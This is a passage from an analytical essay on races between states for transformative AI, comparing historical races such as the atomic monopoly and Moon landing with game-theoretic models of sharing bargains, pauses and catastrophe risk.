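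There were also political limits. President Truman held the military budget below $15 billion when the armed services had asked for $29 billion, partly because he feared that rearmament would provoke a war. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission controlled the bombs and told military planners almost nothing about them until the end of 1947. American officials expected their advantage to be temporary. A 1946 paper in the records of the U.S. State Department argued that the country's preeminence would fade and that it should therefore take the lead on international control before other nations had bombs of their own. A state that expects to lose its lead could instead use force while it is still ahead, but Truman did not.

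### Would the first holder of transformative AI face the same limits?

There are good reasons to think a lead in transformative AI would be easier to exploit than the early American monopoly on the atomic bomb. Transformative AI might help design better bombs and the aircraft to carry them, which an atomic bomb can't do. It might also sort through intelligence quickly enough to find targets that American planners could not. A trained model can be copied quickly, while every bomb of the Nagasaki type needed more than six kilograms of plutonium, and a cyberattack can be carried out without bombers. The American stockpile was also small partly because of peacetime choices, and a government bent on domination would have built bombs faster.

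The Lowy Institute essay goes further and puts the length of the winner's monopoly over AGI at "near infinity". It offers little support for this estimate, which could be right only if the leader made new advances much faster than its existing ones leaked to rivals.

There are also good reasons to think the old limits would return in a new form. The leader would still have to manufacture any weapons its AI designed, and its armed forces would have to learn how to use them. In March 1946, the United States founded its Strategic Air Command to deliver atomic bombs, but the command was still in poor condition when General Curtis LeMay took over in October 1948. Many officers had at first thought of the atomic bomb as just a bigger conventional bomb. A country only three to six months ahead in AI would have much less time to adapt. It would also face rivals with nuclear weapons, and the United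 States could not be confident of defeating the Soviet Union even before the Soviets had any.

Political restraint seems the least reliable of these limits. Truman led a country tired of war, and another president might be less cautious, especially if advisers warned that the lead would last only months. American restraint also failed to reassure Stalin, who wanted a Soviet bomb as soon as possible.

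If AI could compress the several years of manufacturing, training and planning that follow a breakthrough into a few months, the American monopoly on the atomic bomb would be a poor guide to what the winner of an AI race would gain. But if factories and armed forces changed at close to their usual pace, the first state to reach transformative AI might, like Truman, have no easy way to dictate terms with it.

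### The Moon landing

The race to the Moon produced the longest lead of all and one of the smallest prizes. After the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first person in April 1961, President Kennedy asked for a space project that the United States could win. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun recommended a Moon landing because it would require a much larger rocket than either country had, so the Soviet head start would matter less. The United States could thus choose a goal distant enough to give it a chance of catching up, whereas nobody can choose where the threshold for transformative AI lies.

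In May 1961 Kennedy set the goal of landing a person on the Moon, and American astronauts did so on 20 July 1969. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion at the prices of the time, and its last crew left the Moon in December 1972. More than half a century later, no other country has landed people there, but the United States gained mainly prestige from this and no power over anyone.

The Soviet Union lost prestige and the money it had spent on the Moon race. Its giant Moon rocket failed in all four launches between 1969 and 1972, and its officials denied for years that they had been racing. Meanwhile the country turned to space stations, where it could be first again. A state that lost the race for transformative AI might not find a substitute so easily. The Moon race also shows that the length of a lead is a poor guide to V unless the lead brings something useful every year.

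### What happened to pioneers in business

These races are few, and people remember them partly because somebody won. Business offers far more examples, but a similar bias towards winners misled business researchers for years. Many used databases of surviving firms and relied on those firms' own accounts of whether they had been pioneers. In these studies, pioneers appeared to hold about 30 percent of their markets.

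Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, instead searched old periodicals and books to find who really sold each kind of product first. Their 50 product categories ranged from chewing gum to personal computers, and they could identify the pioneer in 36. They counted a pioneer as a failure if it had stopped selling the product under its original brand.

| | Pioneers | Leaders during the market's early growth |
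|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered their markets an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War. In those newer categories, the typical pioneer led the market for five years. Surviving pioneers had an average share of 19 percent, so roughly half of the difference from earlier studies arose because those studies left out pioneers that failed. Golder and Tellis suggest that the later entrants succeeded because they recognised an opportunity and committed large resources to it.

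The results depend on what counts as a new market. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant in copying machines, but Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, object that Xerox pioneered copying on plain paper. Golder and Tellis had anticipated this kind of objection, noting that if the categories are narrow enough, every leader is the pioneer of something. The history of transformative AI could have the same problem, because if one country ends up dominant, people will be tempted to call whatever it did first the decisive milestone.

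Lieberman and Montgomery identify four ways a pioneer can gain a lasting advantage. It can keep its technology to itself, acquire scarce resources before others do, make it expensive for customers to switch, or benefit from a product that becomes more useful as more people use it. The country that leads in AI might do all four; for instance, it could secure chips and electricity early. A leader can also use its early profits to stay ahead. Samsung was first with several generations of memory chips, and it invested the high profits from the start of each generation in the next.

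Followers have advantages too. They can learn from the pioneer's mistakes, and a change in technology can make the pioneer's investments worthless. Lieberman and Montgomery cite research in which imitators copied patented innovations for about 65 percent of the original cost, and copied 60 percent of them within four years. The average delay before a rival entered the market also fell, from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986.

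Pioneers seem to do particularly badly when technology changes quickly. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* reports that Europe's early mobile phone operators lost their advantages in market share and profit when the next generation of networks arrived. Lieberman now thinks first movers do badly on balance, though being first helps in some circumstances. The question remains unsettled, and Franco and colleagues (2009) noted that 839 academic publications had neither proved nor refuted a general first-mover advantage.

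This evidence is a reason to lower estimates of the commercial part of V, especially if AI continues to change quickly. It does not rule out a rare but enormous payoff, which Golder and Tellis thought might explain why firms still rush to be first. It also has little bearing on coercion, because a company that invents a product usually can't use it to stop competitors from making their own, while a state with a decisive strategic advantage could stop its rivals.

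### The races compared

The more an early lead settles the outcome, the more tempting it is to take risks to get it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that must trade safety against speed, and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of victory. If the people who expect transformative AI to give a decisive advantage are right, a race for it would combine that temptation with a danger to everyone.

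| Race | Prize (V) | Penalty (L) | Interim payoff | Visibility of the finishing line | Shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | Legal monopoly, usually for up to 20 years | None in the textbook model beyond money spent; lost business in practice | None in the textbook model | Clear, though its distance is uncertain | Usually slight |
| Stockpile | A small edge that rivals can match | Weakness that more weapons can repair | Each weapon is useful at once | No line, but rivals can count weapons | War |
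| Atomic bomb | Four-year monopoly | Devastation for Japan; four years of exposure for the Soviet Union | Almost none | Clear, though its distance was uncertain | Nuclear war once others had the bomb |
| Moon | Mainly prestige | Embarrassment | Better rockets and earlier space "firsts" | Public and fixed in advance | Almost none |
| Transformative AI | Disputed, from a brief lead to lasting dominance | Disputed, from lost markets to lost independence | Already large | Unknown, and perhaps no single line | Possibly a catastrophe for everyone |

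## How the gap between leader and laggard changes the incentive

Two states that face the same prize and the same penalty may behave very differently if one is far ahead. A laggard with little chance of winning might give up, as distant followers do in some patent races. But a leader that felt safe would have less reason to offer its rival anything. Stafford and Trager built their model to find out when these two tendencies allow a bargain. They call their July 2022 draft preliminary, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which hosts it, lists no journal version.

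### The rules of the game

Each period of the game has four steps. First, each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1. Second, chance determines whether each state that did research makes a discovery and whether its work causes a failure, such as an accident with a new system. Third, both states learn whether either has reached transformative AI (TAI). Fourth, the state with more knowledge decides how much of its extra knowledge to give to the other. The discoveries form a chain, and each new one at the front has the same chance of being TAI.

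An ordinary discovery brings a benefit in every later period, even after the race is over. The leader takes all of this benefit if only it has the discovery, but the two states split it equally if both do, so a leader that shares a discovery gives half of the benefit to the laggard. A failure harms both states equally, whoever caused it. The laggard can use a shared discovery without risking a failure, because the leader has already tested it.

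In every period after one nation reaches TAI, the winner gains τ and the loser loses κ. With a discount factor of 0.95, the prize V is 19τ and the penalty L is 19κ.

Without an agreement, the race can take two forms. In a perpetual race, both states do research until one of them reaches TAI. In a limited race, the laggard drops out for good once it falls too far behind. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, the race is perpetual, because research is then worth doing even when the laggard has almost no chance of winning.

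The states can also make a bargain in which the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader stops sharing once it makes the last discovery, TAI. If the leader fails to share before then, or the laggard does any research, they race from that point on. The bargain depends on this threat because no court could enforce it.

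Under this bargain, the leader continues at full speed, so TAI still arrives, and everyone knows in advance which state will develop it first. The laggard saves the cost of research, and both states avoid the failures that the laggard would have caused. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that for the most dangerous technologies, a total ban on some research might be better for humanity than the bargain.

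### Too close or too far apart

If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a race in the model is easiest to avoid when one side is far ahead, because a distant laggard quits even if the leader offers it nothing. If they are worth somewhat more, the laggard won't quit on its own, but the leader will share with it at any distance to avoid the accidents it would cause. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect.

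If ordinary discoveries are worth even more, a large gap makes the race harder to avoid. The laggard never quits, and a leader far ahead would rather accept the risk of accidents than give away its knowledge. The leader shares only if the laggard is close enough to threaten its victory, but a laggard that is very close would rather try to win. A bargain is possible only when the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, no bargain is possible whatever the gap.

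In the main example, a state that does research makes a discovery in 40 percent of periods, and one new discovery in ten is TAI. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 a period. Each state's research also causes failures that lower both sides' payoffs by an average of 0.25 a period. Winning is worth 1 a period and losing is worth −4, which puts L at 76 and the stakes at 95. If both states race, a laggard one discovery behind has about a 35 percent chance of winning. The chance falls to 24 percent at a gap of two and 17 percent at a gap of three.

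Stafford and Trager plot only how much each state gains or loses by keeping to the bargain. The table gives the payoffs that follow from their assumptions. The leader's payoffs are what it expects just after making a discovery, when it has to decide whether to share, and they exclude anything it would get whether or not it shared.

| Gap | Leader shares | Leader keeps its discovery | Laggard accepts | Laggard races | Result |
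|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.8 | 23.7 | −2.4 | 1.7 | The laggard refuses |
| 2 | 26.8 | 26.0 | −2.4 | −4.7 | Bargain |
| 3 | 26.8 | 27.3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | The leader refuses |

The bargain holds only at a gap of two, where the leader prefers it by less than 1 point. At larger gaps the laggard would gladly stop, but the leader does better by keeping its discoveries and racing. With these numbers, the Hopeless Laggard effect would appear only if an ordinary discovery were worth 0.5 a period or less. If it were worth less than about 0.33, a distant laggard would quit without any bargain.

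### Why a larger penalty can make agreement possible

If the penalty for losing is only 1 a period, L falls from 76 to 19. These lower stakes make the laggard more willing to agree. Even at a gap of one, it expects 23.5 from the bargain and 21.0 from racing. But the leader now refuses at every gap. At a gap of one, it expects 27.9 from keeping its discovery and still only 26.8 from sharing it.

The leader's payoff from sharing is the same in both cases, because under the bargain it never loses. Its payoff from racing depends on L, because the laggard might overtake it. The bargain protects the leader from losing, but the leader has to give away knowledge in return. When L is small, the protection isn't worth the knowledge given away.

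The same calculation for other penalties gives these results:

| Penalty per period (κ) | Total penalty (L) | Gaps at which a bargain holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | None |
| 2 | 38 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 47.5 | None |
| 4 | 76 | 2 |
| 5.5 | 104.5 | 2 and 3 |
| 6 | 114 | 3 |

As the penalty grows, the leader becomes willing to share with more distant laggards, while the closest laggards become less willing to stop. A larger penalty therefore helps states that are some way apart reach a bargain, but it can prevent one between near equals. At a penalty of 2.5, the closest laggard already refuses to stop, and the leader won't yet share with one further back. The exact cut-offs aren't reliable, because the model counts knowledge in whole discoveries. Stafford and Trager warn that bargains at a gap of one discovery may be an artefact of this. No one knows how many discoveries an American lead of three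 to six months would represent, so the model can't show whether the gap between the United States and China would allow a bargain.

The bargain is less attractive to the laggard than it looks. In the main example, the laggard gains about 35 from the shared discoveries, but loses about 35 from its certain defeat and about 3 more from the leader's failures. The leader is in effect compensating it for losing. A government might accept that if it expected to lose markets, but probably not if it expected to lose its independence, because the winner could then take away the compensation too. This cannot happen in the model, where the benefits of ordinary discoveries continue forever after the race. The laggard in the model also has no way to sabotage or attack the leader's project, though Stafford and Trager mention adding this as a possible extension.

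### When one side can't see what the other is doing

So far both states have known everything about each other's research. Stafford and Trager also consider two cases in which one state knows nothing about the other's research.

In the first, the laggard can do research in secret. It takes little risk of falling behind, because it still receives the leader's older discoveries even if its own research fails. But using its secret discoveries would reveal that it had cheated, and so would an accident. For some parameter values, the laggard gains by cheating, and the leader, expecting this, never agrees to share. For others it doesn't gain, especially if TAI is probably a long way off or accidents are likely or very harmful. In some cases it wouldn't gain even if it could never be caught, because it would be spending money on research when it could get the leader's results for free.

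In the second case, the laggard can't tell when the leader has made a discovery, so the leader promises to share one at fixed intervals. Since discoveries come at random, no interval keeps the gap steady. With the example's 40 percent chance of a discovery each period, sharing every second period would on average give knowledge away faster than the leader produced it, and sharing every third period would let the gap grow. After several periods without a discovery, the leader may have nothing left to share. The laggard can't distinguish this from cheating, so the bargain ends. Such bargains can still be worth making if ordinary discoveries are moderately frequent and moderately valuable, and each has only a small chance of being TAI.

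These results show that a bargain doesn't always need inspections on both sides, but they don't settle what happens in the more realistic case where each side is hiding something.

### Why payments can unravel

The leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race. Unlike sharing knowledge, this would let the gap widen over time, so an unexpected quarrel would be less likely to restart the race. For some parameter values, payment works where sharing doesn't. But the leader pays only because the laggard might race, and that threat weakens as the gap widens.

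Suppose the leader pays the laggard not to race. If the laggard would give up anyway at a gap of five, the leader would stop paying there. At a gap of four, the laggard knows that the leader's next discovery will end the payments, so it would rather race while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee this, so it won't pay at four either. The same reasoning applies at three and at two, so they never make a deal. A single large payment in advance wouldn't work either, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

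Payments unravel like this when ordinary discoveries come quickly and TAI is probably far off. If discoveries were rare, the laggard at a gap of four could expect many more payments before the next discovery and might keep to the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because the gap never widens.

Stafford and Trager mention that, instead of money, the leader could offer the laggard use of its AI over the internet without revealing how it works. Such access has the same weakness as money. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe how quickly it can be lost. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide, and firms and public bodies in allied countries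 suddenly lost access. A rival asked to give up its own research in return for such access would have good reason to refuse.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent

Stafford and Trager's main evidence that such bargains can work is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and all the parties promised to help spread peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks for secret weapons work and advises states on running reactors safely. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear powers could increase vastly within a decade. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them.

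The negotiations resemble the model in some ways. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a treaty to stop nuclear weapons technology from spreading, but it offered other countries little in return. Several of the countries that objected had been close to the bomb for years. In 1958 American intelligence had judged them able to build one within a decade. The superpowers added guarantees on peaceful nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect here, because some states were close enough to the bomb to worry the superpowers, while most were far enough away to value help with nuclear energy more than a weapons programme.

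The political scientist Dane Swango argued in 2014 that the treaty was not a bargain of this kind, because the United States had not committed itself to helping the states that renounced nuclear weapons and was willing to share technology with some states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that, whatever Washington intended, the promise of help was essential to winning over the states that had to give something up. They can support this with Swango's own report that non-aligned countries and the superpowers' allies demanded something in exchange for joining.

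This is a good explanation of why states signed the treaty, but a weaker one of why they keep to it. In the model, the laggard stays out of the race because racing would end the flow of knowledge. That threat was weak if states outside the treaty could get the technology too. It became stronger after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, when most major suppliers began to require non-proliferation commitments from the countries they helped. The treaty therefore came closer to matching the model several years after it was signed.

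India also shows the danger of sharing. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Canada agreed in 1955 to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided 21 tons of heavy water for it in 1956. The reactor was ideal for making weapons-grade plutonium, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear explosion. India never joined the treaty and so did not violate it, but the civilian help had still brought it closer to a bomb. Stafford and Trager cite research suggesting that states which receive civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. One of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that scholars still dispute whether the whole arrangement has done more harm than good.

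The nuclear powers' record also matters to a state deciding whether to trust a leader. The treaty obliges them to give up their own weapons eventually, but sets no deadline. Stafford and Trager leave this promise out of their model. In May 2026, the third review conference in a row ended without agreement. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blames the nuclear powers' resistance to serious talk of disarmament. A dispute over Iran, a party to the treaty, was another obstacle. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran, and that Iran objected because the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear facilities under international safeguards.

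The treaty suggests that states will accept civilian technology in return for restraint. It is weaker evidence that this exchange kept the number of nuclear powers at nine, because alliances helped too. Many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection. Nuclear weapons also already existed in 1968, and five states had them. Stafford and Trager call this difference from AI significant, although they think the basic strategic problem is similar. A country without the bomb that signed the treaty agreed not to catch up, and it already knew what living without the bomb was like. A laggard in the AI race would have to let its rival become the first to hold a technology whose effects nobody has seen.

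### Three assumptions that could change the result

The model has only two players. With three, a laggard that stopped would also need to be sure the other laggard had stopped, and the leader would have to share with both. Anything the leader shared with one could reach the other. The nuclear treaty has many members, but the two superpowers could write the first draft together because both already had the bomb.

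The second assumption is that shared knowledge doesn't make the laggard a faster researcher. In the model, each shared discovery takes the laggard a step closer to TAI, but the leader has just taken a step as well, so the gap stays the same. If the laggard starts racing again, its chance of making a discovery in any period is still 40 percent. This assumption is doubtful for AI, because a good model can help build the next one. After some years of sharing, a leader might find that the gap was the same size but that its rival could now close it much faster. The leader could reduce this risk by sharing only knowledge that is useful in hospitals and factories but of little help in AI research, if it could tell which knowledge that was.

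The game also ends for good when one state reaches TAI. If the loser could catch up within a few years, the stakes would be smaller. If the winner's gain of 1 and the loser's loss of 4 lasted only five periods, the stakes would be about 22, compared with 95 in the main example and 38 in the example where the leader refused a sharing bargain at every gap. A short-lived lead would therefore make such a bargain harder to reach, although both sides would also have less reason to race.

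A different kind of cooperation is possible if the race has no finishing line. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can always develop their technology further, but risk a disaster if they get too far ahead of safety research. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the cooperative outcome, the laggard races to catch up, and the leader slows down and waits if safety isn't too far behind. Once they are level, both advance only as fast as safety does. This closes the gap, whereas Stafford and Trager's bargain requires keeping it open.

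That model has no final prize to lose, so a leader can let the other firm catch up. But it will wait only if it expects the other firm to slow down afterwards. In one example, a leader that waits gets 0.3396 if the other firm then keeps racing, slightly less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing from the start, so it races.

### Do people who fall behind give up?

Models of discouraged laggards assume that players calculate their chances rationally. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave by having 338 participants race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race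 lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often, and players who were ahead less often. This is the opposite of giving up, but players couldn't quit, so the experiment can't show whether a hopeless player would have. The finding is also fragile. The researchers looked for it only after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses, and its statistical significance depended on whether they accounted for each player's first move. The pattern held for players who had just chosen the safe option, but the estimate was slightly reversed for those who had just chosen the unsafe one. The opponent's last move was a much more reliable predictor. Players were clearly more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so.

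Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, expect more caution from some laggards. In their model, a laggard that is not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because its players were equally capable and the one behind could take the lead with a few bold moves. A state with a realistic chance of recovering may well become more reckless as it falls further behind, and stop only when that chance is gone.

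### Export controls and open models

Governments and companies can also change the gap on purpose. Export controls are meant to widen it. Releasing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, narrows the gap between the developer and those behind it. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that doesn't impose export controls is already sharing technology, so the laggard could see new controls as the end of a bargain.

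Controls on chips instead slow the laggard's own research. If they halved its rate of discovery in the main example, its chance of winning at a gap of two would fall from 24 percent to about 1 percent. The leader would then expect about 47 from keeping its discoveries and only 26.8 from sharing them, so it would refuse the bargain at every gap. The laggard would continue its research, because ordinary discoveries would still more than cover their cost. It would still face the penalty, but with almost no chance of avoiding it by winning. Successful controls could therefore leave a laggard that might have accepted a bargain with little to lose from sabotage.

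*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) compares hardware controls with better protection of secrets. In its main scenario, the follower starts six months behind. Each month it closes about 11 percent of the remaining gap by copying the leader's methods, which accounts for 81 percent of its initial progress. If the leader stopped, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, because it would have less and less left to copy. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, roughly as hardware controls might, would add 1.3 months, while halving its rate of copying would add 2.9 months.

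This doesn't prove that secrecy works better than chip controls, since nobody knows which would be easier to achieve. In a simpler version of the model, cutting either the follower's own research or its copying by 10 percent adds the same 0.6 months. Gan also took the starting figures from an outside scenario rather than measuring them.

Gan considers a different agreement, in which both countries pause. Each needs time to respond if the other secretly resumes. A follower that was six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Countries that are nearly equal therefore find it harder to agree, as in Stafford and Trager's model when the penalty is large.

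In Gan's model, too much inequality discourages the follower from cooperating, whereas in Stafford and Trager's a large gap discourages the leader. In Gan's main example, both countries expect an equal share of control if they race, and an agreement can last until about month 19. If the leader expected 60 percent, the agreement could last only until about month 3, because the follower would gain less by cooperating and be more tempted to cheat. In both models, a government that widens its lead before negotiating may reduce the scope for an agreement.

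A leader that released its best models as open-weight models would share them with everyone and ask for nothing in return. It couldn't threaten to take back a model that others had already downloaded, so the laggard could use the model and keep racing.

Sharing with a delay might solve part of this problem. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader in a bargain could hand over all its research up to a certain date. A leader that released each model a year late would similarly keep the gap roughly steady. Its rival would have less reason to spend money reproducing a model it could soon get for free, but just as much reason to reach TAI first. Releasing a model also gives away less than sharing the research, because a finished model doesn't fully reveal how its developer trained it.

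China, which is behind in the race, makes some of the most capable open models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, an open-weight model that British and American government institutes tested on cyberattacks. It completed a simulated break-in to a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. It scored 32 percent on a test of exploiting flaws in browser software, compared with 24 percent for the best earlier open model. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open models still trail closed ones on such tasks, but that the gap is narrowing.

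Moonshot's release narrowed the gap for every country behind the United States and China, though it did not by itself bring China closer to the front. It also gave customers a free alternative to American models, which reduces what the leader can earn from being ahead. American controls may have made that alternative more attractive. After access was suddenly withdrawn in June 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries keep open models in case they lose access again, even though open models are less capable than the ones they might lose.

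## When hurrying endangers both sides

A government in a hurry might skip tests or release a system that nobody can control, and the resulting disaster would harm other countries too. Researchers have modelled whether a great enough danger to both sides would make them slow down. They disagree, and one concludes that the size of the disaster makes no difference.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), uses a very simple model in which two identical countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. Accelerating takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI. That country gets a benefit A, and the other gets B, which is positive because it can use the technology too. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country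 wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If at least one accelerates, both suffer a loss c when AGI arrives, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

A is the prize V, and B is a negative penalty, −L, so A − B equals the stakes, V + L. By accelerating alone, a country raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − x. It does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, if

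(0.5 − x)(V + L) > c.

If c is larger than that, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium. Suppose A is 100, x is 0.3 and c is 12. The table gives one country's expected payoff for two values of B.

| Own pace | Rival's pace | B = 60 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 80 | 55 |
| Accelerated | Normal | 76 | 61 |
| Normal | Accelerated | 60 | 25 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 68 | 43 |

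When B is 60, the stakes are only 40. A country that accelerates alone gains 8 and loses 12, so the countries are in a coordination game. When B is 10, the stakes are 90 and accelerating alone gains 18, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. The danger is 12 in both columns, so whether a danger is large enough to stop a race depends on the stakes. At this level of danger, the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the stakes pass 60. Two governments in the right-hand column could escape the dilemma if they came to believe the danger was greater than 18, or if they agreed to share enough of the benefits to bring the stakes below 60.

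Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does the countries collect ordinary returns on their research. If each country must keep to one pace throughout, restraint lasts when the ordinary returns a country would lose each round by accelerating alone exceed its net gain in the race multiplied by the odds that AGI arrives in that round. With B at 10, the net gain is 18 − 12, or 6. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, the odds are 1 to 9, so restraint lasts only if the normal pace brings in at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone would.

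That seems unlikely, because a country that moves resources from safety into new capabilities will probably have better products to sell for a while, and those ordinary returns would give it another reason to hurry. Even with B at 60, an extra 0.45 per round from accelerating alone would be enough to end the restraint.

The prospects for restraint improve if the countries can respond to each other. Suppose each threatens to accelerate permanently as soon as the other does, and ordinary returns are the same at either pace. A country that breaks the agreement then has an advantage for only one round, but ensures that it will eventually suffer the loss of 12. Under Abraham and colleagues' formula, restraint can last even with B at 10, as long as AGI has less than a two-in-three chance of arriving in that first round. They stress that the threat works only if each country can detect the other's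 acceleration. It also works so well partly because a lead can't build up in the model. A country that hurries for one round starts the next one even with its rival, whereas in a real race it would probably keep some of its lead.

### When the second country's haste adds danger

In this model, one country's acceleration imposes the full cost c on both. The other can then improve its chance of winning by accelerating too, without adding to the danger. Mutual racing is therefore always an equilibrium, even if c represents human extinction. Abraham and colleagues list the fixed cost among the model's limitations. This assumption is hard to defend for most dangers, because two hurried projects can have two accidents, and each side's haste leaves the other less time to be careful.

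Suppose instead that the first country to accelerate creates a danger of 12, the second adds to it, and the other numbers stay the same.

| Danger the second country adds | B = 60 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both hold back or both race | Both race |
| 12 | Both hold back | Both race |
| 24 | Both hold back | One races and the other holds back |

If each country's haste adds 12, the countries no longer face a coordination game. With B at 60, each does better by holding back even if its rival races, so neither needs to trust the other. With B at 10, both still race, and each now gets 31 instead of 43.

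In the bottom right corner, the countries are playing chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each wants to race if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other races. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI because, with a fixed cost, it would require an odd condition, such as a slower country being more likely to win. But chicken can arise without any such condition if danger rises steeply when both countries hurry. In chicken, a government gains by convincing its rival that it will never stop, so greater danger can make one country more reckless while it restrains the other.

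Greater danger can also undermine an agreement. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Each country keeps its promise because the other would restart its own programme on discovering a breach. But restarting also raises the risk to the country that does it. If the chance of catastrophe in a two-sided race were above about 53 percent, and Gan's other figures stayed the same, the cheated country would do better to stay paused. Its rival would know this, so the threat to restart would no longer deter cheating.

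Gan also considers a much higher risk, taken from an outside scenario, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At first the leader's threat to restart is not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower from cheating. After about six months, safety research has reduced the danger of a race enough to make the threat credible. A pause between these two countries would therefore be least secure at the beginning, when the technology was most dangerous.

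### Pausing, racing and the choices in between

Most of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In their model, several teams of differing ability decide how much safety to give up for speed, and the chance of disaster depends on how much the winner gave up. The danger can rise with the number of teams, with how much they know about one another's abilities, and with the enmity between them, meaning how much each would mind another's victory. Enmity plays much the same role as the penalty L.

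Roussel and colleagues adapted this model to two states and made one important change, which was to let a disaster be much worse than defeat. Each state either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe, or races, which brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- the capability gap between the states;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if winning brings nothing extra to 1 if the winner takes everything;
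- the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, which determines how far a small advantage decides the race.

Since V is 1 on this scale, the winner's advantage equals the stakes, V + L.

The danger here depends on who wins, unlike in Abraham and colleagues' model. A state that pauses while its rival races may still win, in which case there is no catastrophe. When the two states are level and uncertainty is low, the overall risk is about 12 percent if one races and 15 percent if both do. A state can therefore have a good reason to pause even if its rival races.

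Roussel and colleagues distinguish four strategic outcomes. The ranges below show how harmful losing control must be to produce each one, according to their formulas, when the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low. In the right-hand column, the leader would have an 88 percent chance of winning if both states made the same choice.

| Outcome | Level states | Clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption: both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
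| Trust: both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Subversion: the leader pauses and the laggard races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony: both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

By these figures, a government should pause, even if an equally capable rival races, if it thinks losing control would be ten times as bad as winning would be good. A clear lead removes the need for trust, but it can also tempt the trailing country to exploit a cautious leader. In the middle of the range, a leader that pauses has to expect its rival to keep going.

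The 15 percent risk has a weak basis. Roussel and colleagues chose it after reviewing surveys of AI researchers. In one, 38 to 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale, while median estimates for human extinction are often around 5 percent. These are opinions about how AI will turn out overall, but the model requires the extra risk a state creates by racing instead of pausing, which the surveys did not measure. A pause would not remove every risk either, since a system can fail after years of testing.

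These thresholds depend heavily on how risky racing is. If racing had the same speed advantage over pausing but carried only a 5 percent risk of losing control, evenly matched states could sustain a mutual pause only if losing control were at least 6.8 times as bad as winning would be good, up from 1.6. For a state to pause whatever its rival did, losing control would have to be about 32 times as bad, up from 8.9.

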